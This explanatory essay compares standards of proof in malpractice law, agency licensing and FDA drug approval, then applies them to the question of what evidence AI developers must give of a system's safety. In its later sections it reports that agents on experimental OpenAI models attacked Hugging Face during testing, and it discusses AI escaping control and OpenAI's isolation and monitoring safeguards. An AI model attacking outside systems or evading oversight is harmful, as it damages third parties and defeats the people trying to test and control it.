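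Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, used treatment records instead of doctors' reports. Active-duty members of the U.S. military could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their family members could. Frakes and Gruber compared the two groups and also used hospital closures that moved some of these patients to civilian care. They estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, and they found no measurable harm to patients.

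Unlike complete immunity, a move from preponderance to clear and convincing evidence would leave some liability in place, so it would probably reduce spending by less than 5% in similar hospitals. But the study provides little evidence about patients whom doctors refuse to treat, and in the earlier surgical example, ten such refusals were enough to cancel the benefit of preponderance.

### When the law itself changed

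Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue over emergency care by requiring patients to show gross negligence, a far more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Daniel Waxman and colleagues, 2014) compared about 3.8 million emergency visits by Medicare patients in these states and neighbouring ones. The reforms did not reduce scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia, but not in the other two.

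Georgia is especially relevant because its law also required clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence. The stricter standard of proof may not explain the lower charges, though, because Georgia changed the definition of fault at the same time and limited some damages that year. A single state's result could also reflect something else that happened there. A better test would compare places that changed only the standard of proof.

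Emergency doctors have to treat whoever arrives, so they can respond to a change in the law mainly by changing how they treat patients, as in Demougin and Fluet's model. If a far more protective law barely changed the number of scans and admissions, a modest change in the standard of proof may not change them much either. The law may have had little effect because doctors fear being sued at all, not only losing, or because they order scans from habit or to meet patients' expectations. The study did not measure how carefully doctors used the results, so it does not show that deterrence stayed the same.

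Civil forfeiture shows how enforcers may respond to a stricter standard. It allows the government to take property connected with a crime without convicting the owner, and American states require different levels of proof. Local police can often avoid their state's rules by working with federal agencies, which need only a preponderance of the evidence and return part of the proceeds. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Equitable Sharing, and Policing for Profit in the United States* (Jefferson Holcomb, Tomislav Kovandzic and Marian Williams, 2011) found that police received more money through this route where state law was more burdensome or less profitable for them. The comparison does not separate the effect of the standard of proof from the effect of the share of proceeds that police may keep. But it suggests that when a state raises its standard, some cases may move to a court with a lower one.

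## Permission in advance when a mistake could be catastrophic

A licensing board decides whether someone may operate, while a court in a malpractice case decides what happens to a surgeon who already has. Agencies also decide in advance whether to allow nuclear plants, new drugs, building projects and large mergers. Refusing permission stops the act itself, whereas a verdict prevents harm mainly by changing what other people expect from the courts.

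Kaplow finds this problem simpler than setting a standard for liability. The agency has to tell applicants' harmful projects from harmless ones on uncertain evidence. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient is in much the same position, so the comparison with medicine works here, though it failed for lawsuits.

An agency should therefore use base rates. Courts have a reason to ignore them, since verdicts based on how surgeons usually behave can weaken the incentive to take care. But when a decision only determines what happens next, the record of similar plants or drugs helps predict whether the one under review is dangerous. Kaplow warns that unease about base rates would do harm here, as it would if it led doctors to ignore how common a disease is when they read a test result.

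### The permission rule

Let *H* be the harm that a harmful project does to others, *b*′ the private benefit of a harmful project, *b* the benefit of a harmless one, and *p* the posterior probability that the project is harmful. If the agency permits the project, the expected net benefit is

(1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × (*b*′ − *H*)

If it forbids the project, the net benefit is zero. It should therefore forbid the project when *p* × (*H* − *b*′) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, which means

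*p* > *b* / (*b* + *H* − *b*′)

This is the earlier error-cost formula, with *b* as the loss from a mistaken refusal and *H* − *b*′ as the loss from a mistaken permission. Kaplow uses average benefits here because a refusal stops applicants however much they would have gained. His liability model used the benefits of people who were nearly indifferent about acting, because the threat of a penalty first stops those with the least to gain.

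If both benefits equal 1, the threshold is 1/*H*. The last three columns of the table show how strongly the evidence must favour safety before the agency grants permission.

| Harm (*H*) | Forbid if the probability of harm exceeds | Evidence needed if 1% of projects are harmful | If 10% are harmful | If 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 to 11 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
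| 1,001 | about 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 111 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

With a harm of 1,001, the agency must be 99.9% confident that the project is safe before granting permission. If 1% of such projects are harmful, the agency starts out 99% confident, so it needs evidence that is about ten times as probable if the project is safe as if it is harmful. With a harm of 10 and the same base rate, the agency should grant permission unless the evidence favours harm by at least 11 to 1.

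Preponderance, read as a posterior probability above 50%, is right only in the first row. In that row, a harmful project does a net harm of 1, the same as society's loss when the agency refuses a harmless one. Kaplow expects these two losses to be equal only by coincidence. An examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before issuing a licence to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary one.

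The threshold can also be far above 50%. In one of Kaplow's examples, an activity is 80% likely to be harmful before the agency sees the evidence, but the loss from a mistaken ban would be 100 times the gain from a correct one. Evidence that favours harm by 10 to 1 raises the probability to about 98%, and the agency should still allow the activity.

Kaplow presumes that agencies already weigh consequences in this way when they license doctors or approve drugs. Courts do the same when deciding whether to grant an injunction, an order that controls future conduct. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to consider whether the injury is irreparable, whether money could compensate for it, how much hardship each side would suffer, and the public interest. Kaplow finds it odd that the law relies on probabilities alone mainly in lawsuits over past conduct, where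 he thinks doing so is least appropriate.

Many decisions both control future conduct and affect what people do beforehand. Suppose a company can spend $100 million developing a drug that would earn $150 million if regulators approved it. With an 80% chance of approval, the company expects to earn $120 million and goes ahead. If a stricter standard cuts the chance to 60%, it expects $90 million and abandons the project, so patients lose a drug that the regulator never examined. Kaplow would add these effects to both sides of the calculation. They also change which drugs reach the regulator, so the base rate changes with the standard.

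### How the size of the harm enters each model

The next table shows the likelihood ratio in favour of harm that each approach requires before a court imposes liability or an agency refuses permission. The third column uses the numbers from Kaplow's earlier example, in which a slightly lower standard deterred 50 harmful acts and chilled 200 harmless ones. The last column assumes that half of all projects are harmful and that every project has a benefit of 100.

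| Harm | Liability, strongest deterrence | Liability, deterrence balanced against chilling | Refusal of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

In Demougin and Fluet's model, a likelihood ratio of 1 is the standard that deters most, however large the loss. If wrong verdicts also matter in themselves, a larger loss moves the best standard closer to 1 but not past it.

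When the chilling of harmless acts is taken into account, as in Kaplow's model, courts should require less proof of liability as the potential harm grows. In the table, the threshold for liability falls about as fast as the threshold for refusing permission, but only because the table holds everything else fixed. In reality, lowering the threshold for liability also chills harmless acts of greater value, so a court should not lower it that far.

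The permission rule has no such feedback if the pool of applicants is fixed. In the table, each tenfold increase in harm lowers the threshold more than tenfold. A refusal stops the project however much its owner would gain from it, assuming the agency can enforce its decision. Kaplow points out that a utility could hardly run an unlicensed nuclear plant in secret, but people sell banned drugs on a large scale.

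### When the injurer cannot pay

The threat of liability weakens when the possible loss exceeds the injurer's wealth. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

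Suppose an accident at the plant would cost $5 billion, and better safety equipment would cut its annual probability from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The equipment would prevent an average of $5 million in damage each year. But the utility, like the surgeon, could not pay for all the harm, so the equipment would save it only $100,000 a year under strict liability, or $200,000 under a negligence rule with courts that make no mistakes. If the equipment costs $2 million a year, the utility will not install it under either rule.

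A weaker standard of proof cannot solve this. Even if the court took all of the utility's assets after every accident, the expected penalty without the equipment would be only $200,000 a year. The utility may also build a plant that should not be built. If the plant earns $4 million a year and causes average damage of $10 million, the utility still profits. An agency can refuse the licence or make the safety equipment a condition of granting it.

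Shavell found that people with few assets have little reason to buy enough insurance to cover the harm they might cause. If the person with $30,000 insures against a loss of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for damage that the victims would otherwise bear. If a legislature made insurance compulsory, the utility would have to pay for the risk it creates, but it would have a good reason to take care only if the insurer could observe its precautions and adjust the premium.

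A drawback of requiring permission in advance is that the agency may know less about a project than its owner does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with regulation that sets one safety requirement for everyone. Suppose the $2 million equipment prevents $5 million in average damage at plants near cities but only $1 million at remote ones, where an accident would cost $1 billion. If there are equal numbers of each and the regulator can't tell which plants are which, it should require the equipment everywhere, even though this wastes $1 million a year at each remote plant.

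If every owner had $2.5 billion and victims always sued, strict liability would do better than the regulator's uniform requirement. Only owners near cities would install the equipment, which is ideal. But if victims sued only half the time, an owner near a city would save just $1.25 million by installing it, so nobody would. The uniform requirement would then be better, despite the waste at remote plants.

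In Shavell's model, the best policy often combines regulation and liability. The regulator sets a lower requirement than it would without liability, and the fear of lawsuits leads owners of more dangerous plants to exceed it. If owners have too little wealth, or victims too seldom sue, liability adds nothing and regulation must provide all the incentive for safety. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) listed administrative costs as well as knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit as considerations.

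### Harm without a limit

As *H* grows, the permission threshold approaches zero. If the possible harm has no limit, the agency must forbid every project that has any chance of causing it. Since evidence almost never rules out a danger completely, the rule would forbid nearly every project.

But refusing permission can also be dangerous. Under the strongest form of the precautionary principle, regulators must forbid an activity until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this principle is paralysing, because refusal carries risks too and the principle would also forbid refusing. If both granting and refusing permission could lead to unlimited harm, both have infinite expected harm, and the formula can't rank them. An agency could still choose the option that makes catastrophe less likely.

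When harms are finite, the formula can include the lives lost by refusing permission. Suppose a new vaccine would save 1,000 people if it is safe, but would kill 9,000 and save no one if it is not. Permission should be refused only if the probability that the vaccine is unsafe is above 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. If that probability is 5%, permitting the vaccine would lead to 450 deaths on average, and refusing it would lead to 950. An agency that counted only the deaths it might cause by granting permission would refuse, and 500 more people would die on average.

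Using a finite figure for the worst case avoids the paradox, but the decision can then depend on the estimate of a rare disaster, which is usually the hardest number to check. Kaplow allows *H* to stand for the average harm in a class of cases, and rare disasters can dominate that average. If a harmful project usually does harm of 10 but has a one in 1,000 chance of doing harm of 1,000,000, the average is about 1,010. With benefits of 1, the agency should then refuse permission once the probability that the project is harmful reaches about 0.1%, rather than the 10% that would apply if the harm were always 10.

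Engineers avoid estimating every possible loss by deciding beforehand what a system has to withstand. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how the nuclear industry defines a "design basis", the worst environmental conditions a plant must be able to handle. Civil aviation may require that a failure not be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, and that no single fault lead to catastrophe. Setting such requirements makes the decision manageable, but it protects only against hazards the engineers have considered. The paper attributes the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a failure to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

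### Waiting to learn

An agency can often postpone its decision and gather more evidence. It can usually reverse a refusal later, but it may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

If the agency immediately permits the project with a harm of 1,001, benefits of 1 and a 1% base rate, society loses about 9 on average. Without more evidence, the agency should therefore refuse, for a net benefit of zero. Suppose that 90% of safe projects would pass a further study, but only 2% of harmful ones. A pass is then 45 times as probable for a safe project as for a harmful one, well above the required ratio of ten to one. If the agency permits only projects that pass, it gains 0.89 on average from safe projects and loses 0.20 on harmful ones, so the study is worth up to 0.69, or about 70% of the benefit of a safe project. If the study and the delay cost less than that, waiting is better than either permitting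 the project now or refusing it for good.

A slightly less accurate study can be a waste of money and time unless the agency can combine it with other evidence. If 10% of harmful projects would pass, a safe project would be only nine times as likely to pass as a harmful one, and the agency should refuse permission whatever the result.

Waiting helps only if the agency can learn about the danger without causing it. A small trial may reveal a drug's common side effects, but not one that affects 1 in 100,000 patients. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because some patients will die before the trial ends.

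### The best error rates for approving drugs

Drug regulators face this trade-off whenever they design or assess a trial. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of making an ineffective drug look effective. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this error rate should be for 25 of the leading US causes of death.

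They assumed that a drug is equally likely to be effective or to be ineffective with side effects. They measured the harm from each error on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. They set the harm from approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 per patient, an estimate of the average harm from side effects of medical treatment. They set the harm from rejecting an effective drug equal to that of the disease itself, which they estimated from deaths and disability under existing treatments. They then looked for the combination of trial size and approval cutoff that gave the lowest expected harm.

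The table shows some of their results. The last column applies the permission rule to their costs. For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or 9%.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
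| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

The usual 2.5% limit is much too strict for pancreatic cancer in this model and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly under existing treatments. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

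The 27.9% is the probability that an ineffective drug is approved, not the share of approved drugs that are ineffective. If half of candidate pancreatic cancer drugs worked and the trial detected almost 99% of those, about 22% of the drugs that passed would be ineffective. If only one in ten candidates worked, more ineffective drugs than effective ones would pass the same trial, so the best cutoff would have to be stricter.

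Their model also counts the harm from delay, since each extra patient in a trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. The delay from the pancreatic cancer trial does about 4% as much harm as never getting the drug, and the delay from the larger prostate cancer trial does about 10%. Their figures let us calculate the expected loss per 1,000 patients for each of the three options, counting a death as 1.

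| Option | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a trial | 35 | 35 |
| Refuse without a trial | 355 | 25 |
| Run the best trial, then decide | 30 | 3 |

For prostate cancer, a trial avoids most of the loss from approving or rejecting the drug immediately. A trial is only slightly better than immediate approval for pancreatic cancer, because so many patients die during the trial.

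These results depend heavily on the 0.07 figure, which Montazerhodjat and Lo applied to every disease for simplicity. They noted that a drug's earlier trials could give a more precise estimate. If a pancreatic cancer drug had side effects ten times as harmful, the approval threshold would rise from 9% to about 50%, and approving it without a trial would be nearly as bad as refusing it. The calculation also assumes that a bad drug harms only the patients who take it, which limits the possible loss. The permission rule can therefore require only weak proof for a drug that treats a deadly disease, but very strong proof for a project that endangers everyone.

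Regulators have been slow to allow starting odds to count in drug approval. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the FDA published guidance in 2010 on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior evidence, but only for medical devices. It has now issued guidance for drugs as well, which covers using Bayesian methods as the main evidence that a drug is safe and effective. But the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first approach the guidance proposes is still to calibrate a trial to its false-positive rate. A company could therefore use Bayesian methods and still face the same error limit for a deadly disease as for a mild one.

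## How strong the proof of an AI system's safety should be

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe. Some people who worry about advanced AI want developers to bear the same burden, rather than be free to release any system in which outside testers have found no danger. But even if developers bear the burden of persuasion, which systems they can release depends mostly on the standard of proof. A developer that only has to show that its system is more likely safe than not could release one with a 49% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the standard is 99.75%, that chance has to be below 0.25%. A regulator who bears the burden, but only has to show a 0.25% chance of catastrophe, can stop almost exactly the same systems.

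The burden of production matters under any standard of proof. If outside testers have to find the danger, an untested system goes on sale, so the developer gains by giving them little time or access. Requiring the developer to supply evidence of safety keeps an untested system off the market, but a developer might meet a weak requirement by reporting that a team it paid to attack the system found nothing serious.

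Opponents reply that nobody yet knows how to prove such a system safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. This objection applies more to a high standard of proof than to putting the burden of proof on developers, because a developer that had to show only a 50% chance of safety might do so easily.

### What the two errors cost

If a company or agency mistakenly permits a dangerous AI system, criminals may use it to break into computer networks or build biological weapons. The system may also act against people's wishes and escape their control. The company can withdraw an online service, but it can't recall copies of the model that someone has stolen or published.

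Mistakenly refusing a safe system delays its benefits. OpenAI's *AI policy window* lists new medicines, stronger critical infrastructure and wider economic opportunity among the possible benefits. A refusal may also let a less careful rival take the lead. The developer loses revenue too, but a regulator would count this only where it reflects a loss to society as a whole.

An AI system can cause harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI was still testing the models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A standard of proof that applied only to public release would not yet have applied to them. A developer therefore needs a standard for continuing to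 train a model and for letting its own staff use it, as well as for selling it.

Under the permission rule for agencies, a 10% ceiling makes sense if mistakenly permitting a system is nine times as bad as mistakenly refusing one, and a 0.25% ceiling makes sense if it is 399 times as bad.

### A fixed and very low ceiling

One illustrative ceiling from the debate among AI safety researchers is a 0.25% chance, over an AI company's whole lifetime, of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.25% chance would mean about 20 million deaths on average, roughly as many as occur worldwide in four months. The 0.25% ceiling is a guess informed by comparisons with ordinary death rates, and 1% would be defensible on similar grounds.

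Engineers already work to such ceilings. US aviation guidance requires any failure that could kill many of those on board to occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft that flies 100,000 hours therefore has a chance below 1 in 10,000 of each such failure. American bridge designers aim for a chance of failure of about 1 in 4,300 over a bridge's life. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a nuclear power plant to add less than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death or fatal cancer that people nearby already face. The 0.25% ceiling for an AI company allows about ten times the chance of failure that bridge designers aim for, although a collapsing bridge threatens only the people on or under it.

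The best argument for a fixed ceiling on risk is that everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it and would gain little from the system. Nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. A ceiling also limits what a developer can argue. An aircraft maker cannot justify a higher risk of crashes by arguing that its new model is especially useful. Without a ceiling, an AI company with billions of dollars at stake could justify almost any danger with a generous forecast of the benefits.

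However, a ceiling borrowed from aviation leaves out much of the harm of rejecting advanced AI if that AI would cure diseases. When a regulator grounds an unsafe airliner, passengers fly in an older one, and the cost is mostly money. Rejecting such an AI would be more like keeping an effective drug off the market, where patients die because they can't get it.

The total risk also depends on whether the ceiling applies to each company or to the whole industry. If ten companies each ran a 0.25% risk, their combined risk would be about 2.5%, so a single budget for the whole industry would make more sense, though someone would have to divide it among the companies. A company with a lifetime budget of 0.25% that expected to build 20 dangerous systems could allow each of them only about 0.0125%. It is also unclear whether anyone could show that a system meets such a low limit.

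### Weighing the risk against the cost of delay

Refusing a system for the sake of safety can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model considers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

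(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The permission formula gives the same answer, because a mistaken refusal costs each person 1,360 years and a mistaken permission costs 40.

The 97% depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one or two at a time.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Launch now or never, and success brings 1,400 years of life | 97% |
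| The same, but each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| Launch now or never, and success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| Success brings 1,400 years, but one year's delay would remove the risk | 2.4% |
| The same, with the actual world death rate of about 0.8% a year | 0.7% |

The last two rows count the same lives and value them in the same way as the first row, but the acceptable risk is much lower because the alternative is a short delay rather than a permanent ban. With a one-year delay, mistakenly refusing permission loses the lives of those who die that year, while mistakenly granting it deprives everyone of the long life they could have had by waiting. A supporter of a 1% ceiling and a supporter of Bostrom's model could therefore agree about a particular system if both thought another year of work would make it safe.

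Bostrom also considered risk that falls gradually as safety research advances. The best delay in his model is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Rapid progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting barely reduces it. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full use. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

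Economic growth gives another reason to accept some risk. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people become richer.

Suppose, for example, that people choose only once whether to use AI, that it will either multiply everyone's income or kill everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under two assumptions about income.

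| Income multiplied by | If each doubling of income adds the same benefit | If each doubling adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |

If each doubling of income adds half as much to well-being as the last, no amount of wealth justifies a risk of death above one in seven. People who are already comfortable would gain little from more income compared with what they would lose by dying. In Jones's model, planners tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because AI could then save lives as well as end them.

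*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also tries to find the best level of risk, this time for humanity as a whole. It finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be rational to take, though any such estimate is very speculative. It suggests that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should. This is a reason not to leave the decision to a company's leaders, even if they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

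The main objection to Bostrom's figures is that they leave out future generations. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reply to this criticism was that counting only existing people is one part of a plausible view, not the position Bostrom would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and his age group has more to gain from speed than most, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

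### Comparing a release with what a rival would do

A careful company might have to release a system that exceeds any reasonable limit on risk, because holding back would let less careful companies take the lead. It could also use its most advanced systems to defend against dangers from other companies' systems. On this view, what matters is the difference in risk between going ahead and stopping.

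Suppose a careful company's system has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 10% chance. The rival has a 50% chance of releasing its system if the careful company holds back, but only a 20% chance if the careful company releases its own. The total risk is 0.5 × 10% = 5% if the careful company holds back and about 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 5% if it releases. Releasing would therefore make the world safer if the careful company's system had a risk below 3%, even though 3% is twelve times the illustrative lifetime ceiling.

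At least two leading companies have kept the option to reason this way. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added that it would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer was going ahead without adequate ones.

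But every company can make this argument about the others. If the supposedly careful company has underestimated its own risk, which is really 10%, going ahead raises the total risk from 5% to about 12%. Companies have an obvious motive to think well of their own precautions, and they know little about their rivals' unreleased systems. A company that relied on the argument should at least have to produce evidence for its estimates of its rival's risk, its own risk, and how much its decision would change what the rival does.

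An agreement between companies or governments weakens the case for going ahead. Suppose that, if the careful company held back, a treaty would reduce the chance of the rival releasing its system from 50% to 25%. Going ahead would then lower the total risk only if the company's own system carried a risk below 0.5%. So someone who accepts the argument about rivals could support almost as strict a ceiling as someone who rejects it, provided other developers had to meet the ceiling too.

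### Where the three positions part

An example can show how far apart the positions are. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of causing extinction if a company launches it today, and safety research cuts that chance by a fifth every year. Suppose also, as in Bostrom's simplest model, that 2.5% of the people now alive die each year before the launch, and that those who live to see a successful launch can expect 1,400 more years.

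| Aim | Wait before launching | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under a 0.25% ceiling | About 24 years | 0.25% |
| Give people now alive the longest expected lives | About 7 years | 10% |
| Give humanity the best chance of surviving, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | About 21 years | 0.4% |
| Launch before a rival that will be ready in 5 years with a 40% risk | Just under 5 years | 16% |

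If only people now alive count, it is worth waiting another year as long as that raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in that year. This stops being true after seven years. If the launch happens then, about 75% of the people alive at the start could expect to live through a successful launch, compared with 55% under the ceiling. But the earlier launch also carries a 10% risk that there will be no future generations. If their existence counts too, the best wait is almost as long as under the ceiling.

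The largest factual disagreement is about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the system will take more than 500 years to meet the 0.25% ceiling. People who care only about those now alive should then launch at once, despite the 50% risk, while people who care about humanity's survival should wait about 170 years. If research reduces the risk faster, the three launch dates are closer together.

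People also disagree about the starting risk and how rivals will behave. Two people with the same values will reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the system has a 50% chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 1%. With a starting risk of 1%, someone who counts only people now alive should launch immediately, while the ceiling would require waiting about six years.

Evidence about AI cannot settle how much future generations matter, or whether a thousand extra years for one person are worth more than forty years for each of several others. It also cannot settle whether a company may impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it, even when they would gain on average. Someone who would rather keep an ordinary lifespan than accept a 10% risk of death cannot refuse the launch of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse an operation.

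### What companies and governments now require

None of the main current policies states a maximum probability of catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also meet this standard during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

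In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the upper level, Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train any leading model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour.

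Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings new and complicated behaviour.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out reviews for three stages of a model's life, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it, because the company does not yet trust training alone to make the model behave well. Before employees can use the model in ordinary work, it must pass tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions and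 whether people can monitor it. OpenAI requires more tests before public release, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models.

The model and its safeguards must go through a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. This follows the logic of the permission rule in one respect, because the evidence OpenAI asks for depends on the possible harm. An isolated model can do less damage than one with access to the company's source code, internal messages and the internet. But the published account of the reviews gives no figure for how sure the reviewers must be.

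Outside assessors can improve the evidence about a model's safety without changing who decides whether to release it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision.

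Other companies' policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies name levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Several also commit to halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Most of the policies do not rely on numbers. Those of xAI and Magic put much more weight on benchmark scores, but a score on a test of dangerous knowledge measures what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is.

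*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that laws increasingly build on these company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company means to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers catastrophic risks, which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. This definition sets the size of the harm a company must consider, but not how probable the harm may be.

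Under the EU code, a company reports on its model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. According to Blockport, OpenAI will check at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Companies are also expected under the code to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead only if a model meets them. A company that accepts a 0.1% risk and one that accepts a 5% risk could therefore both follow the procedure, though the AI Office could question the reasons for accepting 5%.

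| Requirement | Who produces the evidence | Who decides | Stated standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Anthropic's policy of October 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks below "acceptable levels" |
| EU code of practice | The company | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | The company's own criteria |
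| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | Every leading developer | Not yet specified | "Sufficient safeguards" |

In the first two rows, the company that must prove its system safe also judges whether it has succeeded. A court would never let a surgeon decide whether the evidence of his own care was good enough. Employees who review a colleague's model may be conscientious, but their employer loses money whenever they reject one. Outsiders also can't tell from a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized" whether the reviewers were too lenient.

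The last row comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company called for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of agreed levels of ability. This would address the problem of rivals, because a company that paused would know that its competitors had to meet the same requirement. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first level or the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

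That is too harsh if companies later agree on a level and a test. Until they do, a company could accept the whole proposal and still tolerate a 10% risk. OpenAI's earlier *AI progress and recommendations* has the same gap. It says that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to "robustly align and control" it, which nearly everyone in this debate would accept, whatever risk they think is tolerable.

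### Liability after the harm

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after an investigation that, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, began at the time of the attack. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). It wants civil penalties and a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

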